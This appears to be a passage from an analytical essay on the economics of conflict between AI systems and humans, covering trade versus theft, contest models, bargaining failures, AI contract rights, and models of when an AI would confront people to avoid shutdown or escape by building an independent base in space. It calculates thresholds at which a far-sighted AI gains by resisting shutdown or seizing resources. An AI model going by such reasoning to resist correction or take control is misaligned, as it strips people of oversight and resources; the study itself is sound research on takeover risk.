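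The post assumes that the person can make a hundred videos a day and that the universe lasts one day, and concludes that the AI would attempt a theft with only one chance in fifty thousand of success. This figure leaves out the trade that the AI would lose. A hundred swaps save the AI 1,000 joules and theft would bring in a million, so the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above one in a thousand. That threshold is still very low, but it assumes that the AI loses only the trade if it fails. If it also lost a million joules of its own, it would need slightly better than even odds. In this example, the prospect of punishment protects the person far more than the gains from trade do.

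The example also leaves out the option of buying the energy. Someone who accepts two hamburgers for a video should be willing to accept three for the 10,000 joules needed to make the video. The AI uses 15 joules to make three hamburgers, so it would gain 9,985 joules by buying the energy and 10,000 by stealing it. Even with no punishment for failure, theft would be the better choice only if its chance of success were above 99.85%. This is a much better argument for peace than the exchange of videos for hamburgers, but it depends on a low price. If several AIs bid for the same energy, they could push the price towards 2,000 hamburgers, which is what an AI can make with 10,000 joules. Each AI would then gain little by buying, and theft would look attractive again. Some owners will also refuse any price the AI would pay, particularly if it wants the land they live on.

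Ricardo's result compares trade with being left alone, so it leaves open whether an agent would gain more by conquest. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* imagines that England conquers Portugal instead of trading with it. The English dictator would still want each country to make what it is relatively best at, but whether the Portuguese benefited would depend on the dictator. *Comparative advantage and AI* similarly notes that two agents that can each make something the other wants do at least as well by trading as by keeping apart, but one of them may do better still by killing the other and taking its property. The existence of trade does not show that seizure is unprofitable, since European colonists traded with Native Americans and also took their land.

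### Whether the weaker side can live on its earnings

In 2024 the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made a version of this argument using sunlight. Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose only that fraction by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 out of a fortune of $170 billion. Arnault can afford it, but that gives him no reason to hand it over. Humans could offer to work in exchange for the light, but the AI would accept only if they could use it to produce more of what the AI wants than the AI could produce itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could.

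Yudkowsky also points out that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Workers need food, land and energy, and someone else may have a more valuable use for those resources. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the cost of their hay. According to a reader's comment under *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, the United States had about 20 million horses in 1912 and 4.5 million in 1959. The post itself objects that horses were never trading partners, since they could not refuse to work. This is a fair objection to the example, but people who could not refuse an AI's terms would be in much the same position as the horses.

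Even people who keep their freedom may earn too little. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not what anyone gets paid. Today about 20% of people in Africa are undernourished, and 78% cannot afford a healthy diet, although they all have a comparative advantage in something.

More hopeful economists usually add a further condition. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* argues that people could keep well-paid jobs if something limits the amount of AI without limiting people, such as a shortage of computer chips or a legal cap on the energy and land that data centres may use. If computing power is scarce, an AI that spends an hour on a simple job cannot spend it on a more valuable one, so it may be cheaper to pay a person. Energy is a harder case because people and AI both need it. The same author, as quoted in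 *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*, concedes that owners of AI could bid up the price of energy until people could not afford food, but expects governments to prevent this. People would then depend on the government for protection, which it can provide only if the AI and its owners have to obey it.

Whether taking beats trading also depends on whether AI can fully replace human labor. *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that engines were perfect substitutes for horses but that AI will not be a perfect substitute for people. Some customers may always want a human nurse or musician. But that demand comes mostly from other humans, so it helps human workers only while humans have money to spend. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips has no reason to prefer ones made by humans.

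The sunlight figure also supports the opposite conclusion. Sparing Earth would take so little of an AI's income that it would leave the gap if it valued Earth's light at even a billionth of that income. In the regions model, a very small Δu would be enough to change the outcome. But an agent that cares slightly about a region may also want to rearrange it, as in the Bit Universe, so slight concern for people protects them only if it includes some respect for what they want.

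### When the owners are worth keeping

An agent strong enough to take everything may still do better by taking less. The June 2026 version of *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* models an AI that wants zinc and cares nothing for the humans who own it. If the humans can punish theft, and lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. If the AI is too strong to punish, it never buys zinc in the repeated version of the game, because some form of theft always brings in more. It either steals everything or taxes the humans, taking enough to profit but leaving them a reason to keep mining.

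Let S be what it gets by stealing everything in the first period, s what it gets in each later period after that, and M the tax it could collect every period. With a discount factor δ between 0 and 1 for how much it values the next period relative to this one, it prefers to tax when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − M

If S = 100, M = 40 and s = 10, the AI taxes when δ is at least 2/3. An AI that expects to last for centuries could easily be that patient, and the paper warns that training AIs to care only about the short term might make powerful ones more destructive. The same condition applies when people can flee to a rival AI that steals less. In this model, a patient AI does less damage, but it still seizes resources by taxing people without their consent instead of trading with them.

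Trade resumes if the AI has only one chance to take anything. People can then produce just enough to live on, which leaves little to steal, and a sufficiently patient AI will pay in advance for zinc they have not yet mined. In the model, the AI cannot take the payment back once it has the zinc. An AI this strong presumably could, and people who expected that would not start mining.

Whether the AI does better by taxing people or by taking everything depends largely on s, its income after it has taken everything. The paper assumes that s is lower than the tax, because ruined people produce less and the AI has better uses for its computing power than mining zinc. If the AI could run the mines itself, s might equal or exceed M, and the condition for taxing would fail however patient the AI was. An AI that can easily copy itself or build simple mining robots could run the mines without neglecting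 its more valuable work. An AI that still relied on people to keep its machines running would lose most of what it had taken if they stopped work.

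## How the cost of fighting can consume the gain

In the models of theft above, a strong agent can mostly take what it wants without a struggle. Real owners resist, and each side then spends resources on the fight that it could have used for something else. If the sides spend enough, even the winner may gain little. In the inequality, resistance raises C and also links it to p, because an agent's chance of winning depends on what it and its opponents spend.

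### What equal rivals spend

Economists call such a struggle a contest. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, survey the models, most of which use a formula that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. In its simplest form, a player's chance of winning equals its share of everything the players spend on fighting. Suppose n equally strong players compete for a prize worth V. A player that spends x while the others together spend Y expects to gain

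V × x/(x + Y) − x

Spending one more unit costs 1 and raises the first term by about V × Y/(x + Y)², so the player stops when that expression equals 1. Equal players all spend the same amount, which makes Y equal to (n − 1)x. Substituting this gives

x = V(n − 1)/n², and total spending nx = V(n − 1)/n

When two players fight over a prize worth 100, each spends 25, so together they use up half its value and each expects a net gain of 25. When ten players fight over it, each spends 9, so together they use up 90% of its value and each expects a net gain of 1. If they had divided the prize equally without fighting, each player would have received 50 in the first case and 10 in the second.

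This waste does not mean a player should stay out. The table shows one player's expected gain in the two-player contest when each side spends either 25 or nothing. If neither spends anything, each has an even chance of winning the prize.

| | Opponent spends 0 | Opponent spends 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Player spends 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Player spends 25 | 75 | 25 |

Spending 25 is better than spending nothing, whatever the opponent does. Both players would be better off if neither fought, but fighting is still rational for each, because a player that abstains alone loses everything. Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* makes a similar point about states. With no authority above them, even states content with what they have struggle to reach shared goals. An argument that a war would destroy more than it wins therefore gives an AI a reason to hold back only if that AI would be better off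 holding back.

If entering the contest costs 2, a tenth player would lose by joining, since it would gain only 1 from the fight. At most seven players could enter and still come out slightly ahead. In the two-player case, an agent also has reason to hold back if it can count on an equal split, because the split gives it 50 and fighting only 25. Such a bargain would avoid the waste, but each side needs some reason to trust the other to keep it.

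Spending on fighting in this model rises in proportion to V, so a more valuable prize leads to more fighting. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2021), in *The role of markets on resource conflicts*, find that this holds when people can trade the contested resource at a fixed price. Where there is no market for it, scarcity can increase fighting instead, because each side badly needs what little there is. An agent that can rent another server at the going rate has little reason to value a rival's server above that rate, whereas an agent confined to one crowded machine can't get more capacity elsewhere.

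Agents may also fight over things they produced themselves. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe two agents that divide their resources between production and weapons, then fight over their combined output. If they are equally productive and have 100 units each, each puts half into weapons and can expect to end up with 50 instead of 100. If one is four times as productive as the other, the less productive agent spends 83 units on weapons and the more productive one only 42, because it gives up more output for each unit it diverts from production. The less productive agent then wins two times out of three. An AI that is far better than its neighbours at making things, but no better at fighting, could do badly in such a fight.

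The picture changes when one side is much better at fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas give a version of the contest formula in which the stronger side wins with probability φ when both spend the same amount. Solving the two-player contest with that formula shows that each side spends φ(1 − φ)V. For a prize of 100, this gives:

| φ | Each side spends | Stronger side expects | Weaker side expects |
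|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 98.01 | 0.01 |

Fighting uses up half the prize when the two sides are equal, but only about 2% when one side is much stronger (φ = 0.99). The weaker side puts little into the fight because it has almost no chance of winning, so the stronger side doesn't need to put in much either. The losses from fighting therefore give an AI good reason to leave its equals alone, but little reason to leave much weaker holders alone.

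*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are then enough to deter an attack. As attack becomes easier for both, their welfare falls and then partly recovers.

### Stable holdings or a single winner

Agents that hold territory may fight many times, and winning one round can make an agent stronger in the next. An AI that captures computers can use them to capture more. Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, asked when rivals in this position can each keep something. Anarchy here means a system, which can be quite orderly, where participants can seize and defend resources without regulation from above. Each participant divides its effort between using what it has and fighting to keep or enlarge it. The book version of *Anarchy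 and Its Breakdown* (2009) gives examples including animal territories, Chicago gangs during Prohibition, and miners facing claim jumpers in the California gold rush.

Hirshleifer found that anarchy lasts only if extra fighting effort brings strongly diminishing returns and everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. The first condition concerns decisiveness, which is how much a given advantage in fighting effort improves the odds of winning. Economists usually represent it by raising each side's effort to a power m and treating each side's share of the total as its chance of winning. A side that makes twice as much effort as its opponent wins 59% of the time if m is 0.5, 67% if m is 1, and 89% if m is 3.

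Suppose, as a simplified example, that two rivals each devote the same fraction of their holdings to fighting, and after each round they split the territory in proportion to their spending raised to the power m. If one holds r times as much as the other, it will hold rᵐ times as much after the next round. When m is 0.5, a lead of 4 to 1 shrinks to 2 to 1, then to 1.4 to 1, and the two end up nearly equal. When m is 2, a lead of 1.1 to 1 grows to about 21 to 1 in five rounds, and soon one side has practically everything.

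When anarchy fails, Hirshleifer expects either a hierarchy or what he calls amorphy, in which nobody holds territory and everyone consumes resources while moving around. Fish in the open sea live this way because their food moves too much to be worth defending.

Hausken (2006), in *The Stability of Anarchy and Breakdown of Production*, notes that Hirshleifer treats each rival as a single actor. In that model, the balance breaks down abruptly once decisiveness passes a certain value above one. When Hausken models each rival as a group whose members are tempted to leave the fighting to one another, the balance survives at high levels of decisiveness. Hirshleifer's version seems the better guide to an AI whose copies all work for the same goal, since they would have less reason to shirk. It is hard to say what levels of decisiveness are realistic, because Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical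 estimates of these contest formulas for any kind of conflict, and a struggle over servers might differ greatly from a war over land.

Low decisiveness also protects the weaker side less when its rival is much better at fighting. In the simplified example, if each unit the stronger side puts into fighting is as effective as ten of its rival's, their holdings settle at a ratio of 10 to 1 when m is 0.5 and 10,000 to 1 when m is 0.8. The second ratio is mathematically stable, but it would probably leave the weaker side below Hirshleifer's minimum income.

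### When an intruder backs down

The Tullock contest leaves out the possibility that one side retreats at the first sign of a fight. The biologist John Maynard Smith studied this in the Hawk–Dove game, which Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, extended to disputes over territory. Two animals want a resource worth V. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured. A dove makes a show of strength but retreats if the other attacks. Two hawks are equally likely to win, and the loser suffers an injury that costs it D. (Many later authors write C for this cost, though it corresponds to L in the inequality.) With V = 40 and D = 100, the average results for the animal on the left are:

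| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | (40 − 100)/2 = −30 | 40 |
| Dove | 0 | 40/2 = 20 |

If everyone played dove, each would average 20. But a lone hawk among doves gets 40 every time, so hawks spread until they do no better than doves. This happens when a fraction V/D of the population, here 40%, plays hawk. A dove then averages 0.6 × 20 = 12, and a hawk averages 0.4 × (−30) + 0.6 × 40 = 12. Everyone averages less than if all played dove, yet nobody can do better by changing strategy alone. Maynard Smith and Parker call a strategy evolutionarily stable if a few newcomers who behave differently can't spread in a population that follows it. They measure success in offspring, but the reasoning also applies to selfish agents that choose their strategies, provided the payoffs reflect what those agents want.

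Suppose each animal knows whether it arrived first, and is the holder in half of its disputes and the intruder in the other half. If every animal fights as holder and retreats as intruder, the holder gets 40, the intruder gets 0, and nobody is hurt. Each animal averages 20, the same as if no animal ever fought, but this arrangement is stable because an animal that broke the rule would do worse. One that always fought would get 40 as holder and −30 as intruder, for an average of 5, and one that never fought would average 10. The intruder leaves because the holder will fight, and an even chance of winning 40 isn't worth an even chance of losing 100.

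Respect for territory can therefore arise among agents that care nothing for one another or for fairness. It requires that the harm from injury exceed the value of the territory and that both sides know who was there first. The opposite rule, under which intruders fight and holders retreat, is also stable in the model when holding a territory affects neither strength nor the territory's value. In practice, holders often have more to lose because they have spent time learning and improving their territory, which makes it more likely that holders will fight and intruders will retreat.

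Grafen (1987) found an important limit to this result in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*. How much an animal loses by losing a fight depends on what it could otherwise have expected from life. If territories last a long time, are necessary for success and are almost never vacant, an animal without one has hardly any prospects to lose. Suppose its prospects are worth 10 and a serious injury would destroy them. An even fight for a territory worth 40 then has an expected gain of (40 − 10)/2 = 15, while giving way gains it nothing from that dispute. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. It matters less for speckled wood butterflies, which occupy patches of sunlight on the forest floor. The patches come and go, so an intruder that gives way can soon find another. Rented computing time is more like these patches than like a lasting territory, since capacity keeps coming free. But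 an agent that nobody will rent to could have as little to lose as an animal without a territory.

Grafen also warns that animals may respect ownership less than they appear to. An intruder that retreats may only be checking whether a territory is vacant, or testing several holders in turn before attacking the weakest. An observer who records every early retreat as deference to the holder will miss the fights that decide who owns the territory.

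The possession rule is also vulnerable to a large gap in strength. Let q be the chance that the stronger side wins a fight. If the weaker side holds the territory and is willing to fight, a stronger intruder that attacks expects qV − (1 − q)D. Retreating gets it nothing, so it respects the holder only if

D/V > q/(1 − q)

If the resource is worth 40 (V) and the intruder would lose 100 in a defeat (D), the intruder no longer has reason to respect the holder once its chance of winning (q) rises above about 71%. An intruder that wins 90% of its fights would respect the holder only if it stood to lose more than 360 in a defeat, and one that wins 99% only if it stood to lose more than 3,960. An AI with secure backups might lose very little from a failed attempt.

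Fights may still be rare when strength is so unequal, but only because the weaker side gives way. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the rule "the stronger fights, the weaker retreats" is also stable in this case, and with these numbers it is stable however large the gap in strength. *Dominance, Sharing, and Assessment in an Iterated Hawk-Dove Game* (2019) finds much the same when animals meet repeatedly and can learn from experience. Sharing is stable only if fighting does little harm and the animals are similar in strength, and dominance becomes more stable as the difference between them grows. The dominant agent gets the territory with almost no losses, unless its victims have so little left to lose that they fight despite poor odds.

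### Coalitions against an expander

Weak holders can offset some of their disadvantage by fighting together. Suppose an expanding agent can put three times as much into a fight as any one of ten holders. With m at 1, it has a 75% chance against a single holder but only 3/13, or 23%, against all ten. If m is 2, its chance against one rises to 90% but against ten falls to about 8%, so a higher m helps a coalition that has more force than its enemy. Holders also have a selfish reason to defend their neighbours, since an expander that absorbs the first few will be stronger when it reaches the rest.

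Each holder would still prefer the others to bear the cost. The members of a successful coalition may also fight over what it has won or saved. Garfinkel and Skaperdas conclude that forming groups tends to reduce the overall severity of conflict, even after accounting for these quarrels. But if managing the quarrels costs anything, a single alliance of everyone will generally not be the most efficient arrangement.

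Duffy and Kim (2003), in *Anarchy in the Laboratory (and the Role of the State)*, tested joint defence with human players. In each of 30 rounds, ten players chose whether to be producers or predators, and producers divided their time between production and defence. In theory, about 77% of players would be predators, and producers would spend about 77% of their time on defence and keep about 5% of what they could have made without theft. The groups came fairly close to this, though producers often defended too little. In a few rounds of one session, everyone chose to be a predator, so nobody produced anything.

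In other sessions, an eleventh player first set a level of defence that all producers had to maintain, and predation almost disappeared. Duffy and Kim call this player a government, a term they also apply to a loose confederation of producers that makes and enforces a joint decision to defend itself. The rule has to be binding because a producer that sees no predators has no immediate reason to spend time on defence, and predators return once defence falls. Some of the players in this role tried to eliminate defence so that everyone could produce full-time, but no group ever achieved this.

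Even this success took up most of the producers' time. The players could choose the share of time spent on defence only in steps of 10%, and the lowest step that would deter predators in the model was 80%, which left producers with 20% of their potential output. In general, deterring predators that are θ times as effective as defenders leaves a producer slightly less than 1/(1 + θ) of its potential output. The experiment set θ at 3.4. If θ were 99, the coalition could still deter theft, but only if its members spent more than 99% of their time on defence.

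## Why agents that could share may still fight

Two sides that expect a fight to destroy part of the prize could instead divide it in roughly the proportions they expect from fighting, and keep the part that would have been destroyed. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why wars happen anyway. He set aside leaders who are irrational or who make others bear the losses, and considered only states that act as single rational agents. An AI with settled goals may fit that description better than most governments do.

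### What both sides would accept

Suppose the stronger side has a 70% chance of winning, and that fighting would cost each side the equivalent of 10% of what is at stake. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger side and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weaker. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger side between 60% and 80% is better for both. In general, if side A wins with probability p and the costs of fighting are c_A and c_B, both sides prefer peace when A's share is between

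p − c_A and p + c_B

This is the bargaining range, and its width equals the total value that fighting would destroy or use up. The range always exists under Fearon's assumptions, so an expected profit from war does not explain a war. In the inequality from the first section, the other side can raise T, the value of dealing peacefully, until attacking is no longer worthwhile. An explanation of war has to identify what prevents the other side from doing so.

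A bargain that both sides prefer to war may still be terrible for the weaker side. In the last section's most unequal contest, over a prize of 100, the stronger side expected 98.01 from fighting and the weaker side 0.01. The stronger side would reject any bargain that gave it less than 98.01, so the weaker side could get at most 1.99. An AI that much stronger than people could avoid war and still end up with almost everything.

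Fearon assumes that neither side likes to gamble with what is at stake, which seems plausible for leaders who want to keep their territory and power but may be false of an AI. Suppose a stronger AI needs 90% of a group of servers to complete a computation and has no use for fewer. The weaker side will not settle for less than 20%, so no division works. Drawing lots would work better. If all the servers are worth 100 to each side, a 70% chance of getting them without a fight is worth 70 to the AI, and the remaining 30% chance is worth 30 to the other side.

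Fearon finds indivisible stakes the least convincing explanation for war, since the parties can usually draw lots, take turns, pay compensation or bring in other issues. He notes that mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. But a lottery for indivisible servers works only if each side can trust the other to accept a loss. If the AI loses and can still fight, war is worth 60 to it and accepting the result is worth 0.

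### When the sides disagree about who would win

If the weaker side thinks its chance of winning is 60% while the stronger still thinks its own is 70%, they demand at least 50 and 60 out of 100, and no division satisfies both. The bargaining range disappears whenever the two estimates add up to more than 100% by a margin greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

Rational agents with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, so Fearon attributes such disagreements to private information. The two sides could share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength to get better terms, and each knows this about the other. Real evidence may also be too valuable to reveal. Before the war of 1904, the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once, while Russia's leaders were almost certain they would win and refused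 to make real concessions. Showing them how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

Sides that agree about the odds of winning may still fight if one does not know how much war would cost the other. Suppose the stronger side thinks there is a 70% chance that war would cost its opponent 25 and a 30% chance that it would cost only 10. The opponent would accept a demand for 80 in either case. It would accept a demand for 95 if its cost is 25 but fight if its cost is 10. Since war is worth 60 to the stronger side, demanding 95 has an expected value of 0.7 × 95 + 0.3 × 60 = 84.5. That is more than 80, so the stronger side demands 95 and accepts a 30% chance of war. In a version of this game with a continuous range of possible costs, Fearon proves that a side whose own costs are low enough always makes a demand that carries some risk of war. An AI with good backups might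 have very low costs.

*Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies this to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test can't be converted into its chance of winning a war. AI systems are also hard to interpret and may behave unexpectedly in new conditions, and neither side has a past war between people and AIs to learn from.

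These difficulties make the outcome hard to predict, but both sides might still settle on the same cautious estimate. Goldstein replies that people and AIs may draw different conclusions from the same data, and that many people may assume AIs will always be docile. If each side would lose 10 by fighting, people who were certain of victory would demand at least 90. An AI that correctly put its own chance at 30% would demand at least 20, so there would be no bargain. Goldstein recommends better tests of the abilities that matter in a conflict. Such tests would help most if the AI could not hide its strength, since a side that plans a surprise has good reason to look weak.

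### Striking first

A second group of explanations assumes that both sides know everything relevant but cannot trust each other to keep an agreement. In Fearon's simplest example, two gunslingers would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings do not help, because the one who is shot cannot retaliate later.

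The same problem can remove the bargaining range between states or machines. Suppose two sides are dividing a resource worth 100, and fighting costs each of them 10. Side A wins 85% of the time if it attacks first and 55% if its opponent does, so A needs at least 75 to make attacking unattractive. Its opponent wins 45% of the time by attacking first, so it needs at least 35. Together they need 110, which is more than there is to divide. No division keeps both sides from attacking if the advantage of going first, here 30 percentage points, exceeds the combined cost of fighting, here 20.

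The advantage of striking first could be large between an AI and the people whose computers it runs on, because either side might be able to lock the other out within seconds. Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike often causes war by itself, since the European powers of 1914 had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and makes other problems harder to solve. The comparison with 1914 is less reassuring for AI, because its abilities can change greatly from one month to the next.

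### Bargaining with a side that is growing

Suppose people and an AI share resources that yield 100 units a year, and each side values next year's units at 90% of this year's. Permanent control of everything is then worth 1,000 units. Each side would lose 200 units by fighting a war. People would have an 80% chance of winning this year, but only a 30% chance from next year on, after the AI has grown.

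War now is worth 800 − 200 = 600 to people. If they wait, a later war would be worth only 300 − 200 = 100, so the AI would need to offer them only 10 units a year to keep the peace. Even if the AI lets them have all 100 units this year, waiting is worth only 100 + 0.9 × 100 = 190, so they attack. Both sides would do better if people permanently received 70 units a year and the AI received 30, since these shares are worth 700 and 300, compared with 600 and 0 from war. The AI would be willing to promise this today, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. In this model, as Fearon puts it, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it fears a later attack.

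The speed of the change matters more than its total size. With these numbers, people attack only if the AI's chance of winning is about to jump from 20% to above roughly 24% in a single year. If that chance rose steadily from 20% to 70% over twelve years, the AI could pay people enough each year to make waiting worthwhile.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect fast or sudden growth in AI capabilities: models improve predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems increasingly help to improve AI. Slower growth would make a bargain easier to keep, so Goldstein proposes limiting how fast capabilities rise and preventing AIs from improving themselves.

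Negotiating such limits raises a similar problem, because they determine who will be stronger later. An AI becomes easier to defeat if it accepts an off-switch, as do people if they let an AI improve itself. Fearon gives the comparable example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The Winter War followed. He adds that a rising side can sometimes avoid attack by giving up some of the sources of its new strength. An AI might do so by leaving part of its computing power under human control, if it could show that it had no more elsewhere.

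Goldstein also worries about how far a war would go. People limit wars partly by recognising obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. Each side spares the other's civilians in the hope that its own will be spared. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AIs physical territory. They would then have something to lose, but also a base to operate from.

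### Contracts between people and AIs

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) proposes making peace more valuable by letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue. The proposal concerns AIs strong enough to have some chance of winning a conflict with humanity, but not certain to win. Under present law, an AI belongs to a company, which may shut it down or retrain it at will. The company benefits from replacing an AI whose goals differ from the company's, while other people bear much of the risk that the AI will retaliate.

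Salib and Goldstein model the resulting conflict with these payoffs, listing the humans' first. "Attack" means trying to permanently disempower the other side, which for humans includes shutting the AI down.

| | AI attacks | AI does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans do not attack | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The incentives form a prisoner's dilemma, as in the last section's two-player contest. Each side does better by attacking, although both would prefer peace. The exact payoffs are arbitrary, but their order reflects an assumption that attackers have the advantage. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other payoffs are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve.

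Some obvious remedies fail in this model. Threatening to punish an AI for attacking does little to deter it if it already expects to be shut down. A right not to be shut down harms humans about as much as it benefits the AI, and humans might withdraw it later. A contract not to attack can't be enforced, because a successful attack would leave no court to sue in.

Courts can enforce smaller deals, however. For example, an AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. In the model, each completed trade is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000 but happens only once and ends all trade. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than a successful attack is worth, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful partner.

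Either side would still attack if it expected the other to do so, because it gets 1,000 if both attack and 0 if it is attacked without fighting back. Contracts have therefore turned the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which peace and war are both stable and the outcome depends on trust. If future trade is worth 6,000 to each side, peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the chance of an attack is below one in two. If trade is worth 10,000, that threshold rises to five in six. More trade helps by making peace less sensitive to suspicion, but it does not rule out war.

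The count of 1,667 trades also assumes that both sides value distant trades as much as the next one. If each trade counts for slightly less than the one before, an endless series is worth more than 5,000 only if each trade keeps at least 99.94% of the previous one's value. With daily trades, this means valuing a trade a year away at about 80% of one today, which is not very demanding. But if the two sides traded only once a year, almost nobody would be patient enough.

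An AI that keeps getting stronger is a more serious difficulty. Trade deters an attack only while enough future trade is expected, so an AI that expects to need nothing from people after another thousand trades would gain more by attacking. People who foresee this have a reason to attack earlier. The model also assumes that the value of attacking stays fixed, while an AI that is getting stronger can expect to win more often and lose less. Salib and Goldstein answer part of this with an argument from comparative advantage, whose limits an earlier section described, that human labour may keep its value for a long time. They also say that rights are not a panacea. Goldstein, in a paper on war, includes property and contract rights among the remedies but warns that a power shift can undermine any bargain. The two positions are compatible if AIs grow stronger slowly enough that trade still matters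 to them, but courts can protect the two sides only as long as neither can safely ignore the courts.

### When shutdown gives an AI a reason to confront people

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI that cares nothing for people would take control from them to avoid shutdown. The AI earns 1 unit of reward at each step and values each step at γ times the one before. While it cooperates, humans shut it down with probability h at each step. It can instead confront them, which costs it C and one step's reward but ends the risk for good. The difference between the two choices is

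Δ = [γ/(1 − γ) − C] − 1/(1 − γ(1 − h))

The part in square brackets is the value of confronting, and the last term is the value of cooperating. If Δ is positive, the AI gains by confronting. The table shows the highest cost at which it would do so. The first row uses a lower risk than Saklakov's examples.

| γ | Shutdown risk per step | Value of cooperating | Highest cost worth paying to confront |
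|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 91.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.3 | 48.7 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.3 | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.3 | None |

An AI that cares about the distant future has much more to lose from shutdown, so even a small risk of shutdown can justify a confrontation that carries a large penalty, C. A short-sighted AI would avoid confrontation even if C were zero, because it would lose a step's reward now for a future it hardly values. An AI that strongly objects to harming people has, in effect, a very large C, which Saklakov treats as the aligned case.

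Avoiding shutdown is the AI's only motive in this model. Its reward per step is the same before and after the takeover, so without a risk of shutdown it would never gain by confronting people. The model is therefore about control over the AI itself, not the resources it might take from people. It also assumes that confrontation always succeeds. If failure meant immediate shutdown, the AI in the table's second row would need a better than 52% chance of success to risk a confrontation with a penalty of 1 unit. In the first row, where shutdown is less likely, it would need about 93%. Saklakov's conclusion that a capable, far-sighted AI will confront people by default depends heavily on the assumption of certain success.

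Saklakov then lets humans respond. They can trust the AI or try to shut it down first, and it can cooperate or fight. If Δ is negative, this is an assurance game with two equilibria. Either humans trust the AI and it cooperates, or each side attacks because it expects the other to. If Δ is positive, the AI would betray humans who trusted it, so they try to shut it down first and conflict follows. Saklakov also predicts conflict when Δ is exactly zero. That is too strong, because an AI that gains nothing by fighting could just as well cooperate, though humans would be unwise to rely on it.

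For simplicity, Saklakov keeps Δ fixed while humans decide what to do, although their decision affects the risk of shutdown. With γ = 0.99 and a cost of 20, Δ is about −12 if the risk is 0.1% per step and about +29 if it is 1%. Human suspicion can therefore create the incentive people feared. Lowering the risk of shutdown would make this AI more peaceful, but it would also leave people less protected if they had misjudged it.

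### Leaving Earth instead

Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, suggests that an AI could also escape shutdown by cooperating with people while it builds an industrial base in space, perhaps on Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and useful metals. At first the base would need complex parts from Earth. As the AI learned to make more of them there, people would have less power to shut it down. An early confrontation would be especially harmful to the AI because it would cut off supplies the AI could not yet replace.

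Potapov makes the argument without calculations, but Saklakov's formula can give a rough idea of how strong it is. Suppose a far-sighted AI with γ = 0.99 faces a 1% risk of shutdown each year until it becomes independent, and none afterwards. If it could never become independent, it would accept a loss of up to 48.7 to confront people. If independence took a century, it would accept up to 42, compared with about 31 for fifty years and about 8 for ten. Potapov expects the project to take between several decades and a century, so the prospect of leaving might reduce this AI's incentive to fight without coming close to removing it. The greater losses from an early confrontation could reduce that incentive more.

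People would also have to let the AI become impossible to shut down, and its growing power would give them a reason to attack while they still can. Potapov acknowledges that people may be unable to commit to continued cooperation, and that the AI may be unable to show that it will not exploit its independence.

Potapov also considers why an AI would remain peaceful once it was safe. Earth would no longer limit its growth and people would no longer threaten it, which would remove two of its main reasons for conflict. In Saklakov's model, that is enough to keep the AI peaceful, because it gets no reward from Earth's resources. An AI that could use those resources would still have a reason to come back, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares argued in their reply to Tipler. Potapov concedes that independence does not make an AI benevolent and leaves the terms of a lasting peace to alignment and cooperation.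 The proposal makes an early war less attractive, which may be very valuable if people use the extra time well.

### Agreements between agents that can read each other's code

AIs might be able to inspect one another's intentions, which human negotiators cannot do. Suppose two AIs face the payoffs in Salib and Goldstein's first table, and each hands its decision to a program that can read the other's. If both submit a program that keeps the peace when the other program is identical and attacks when it is not, each AI gets 3,000. If one submits a program that always attacks, the other program attacks too, and the AI that submitted it gets 1,000. The two AIs can therefore keep the peace in a single encounter, without a court or any prospect of future trade.

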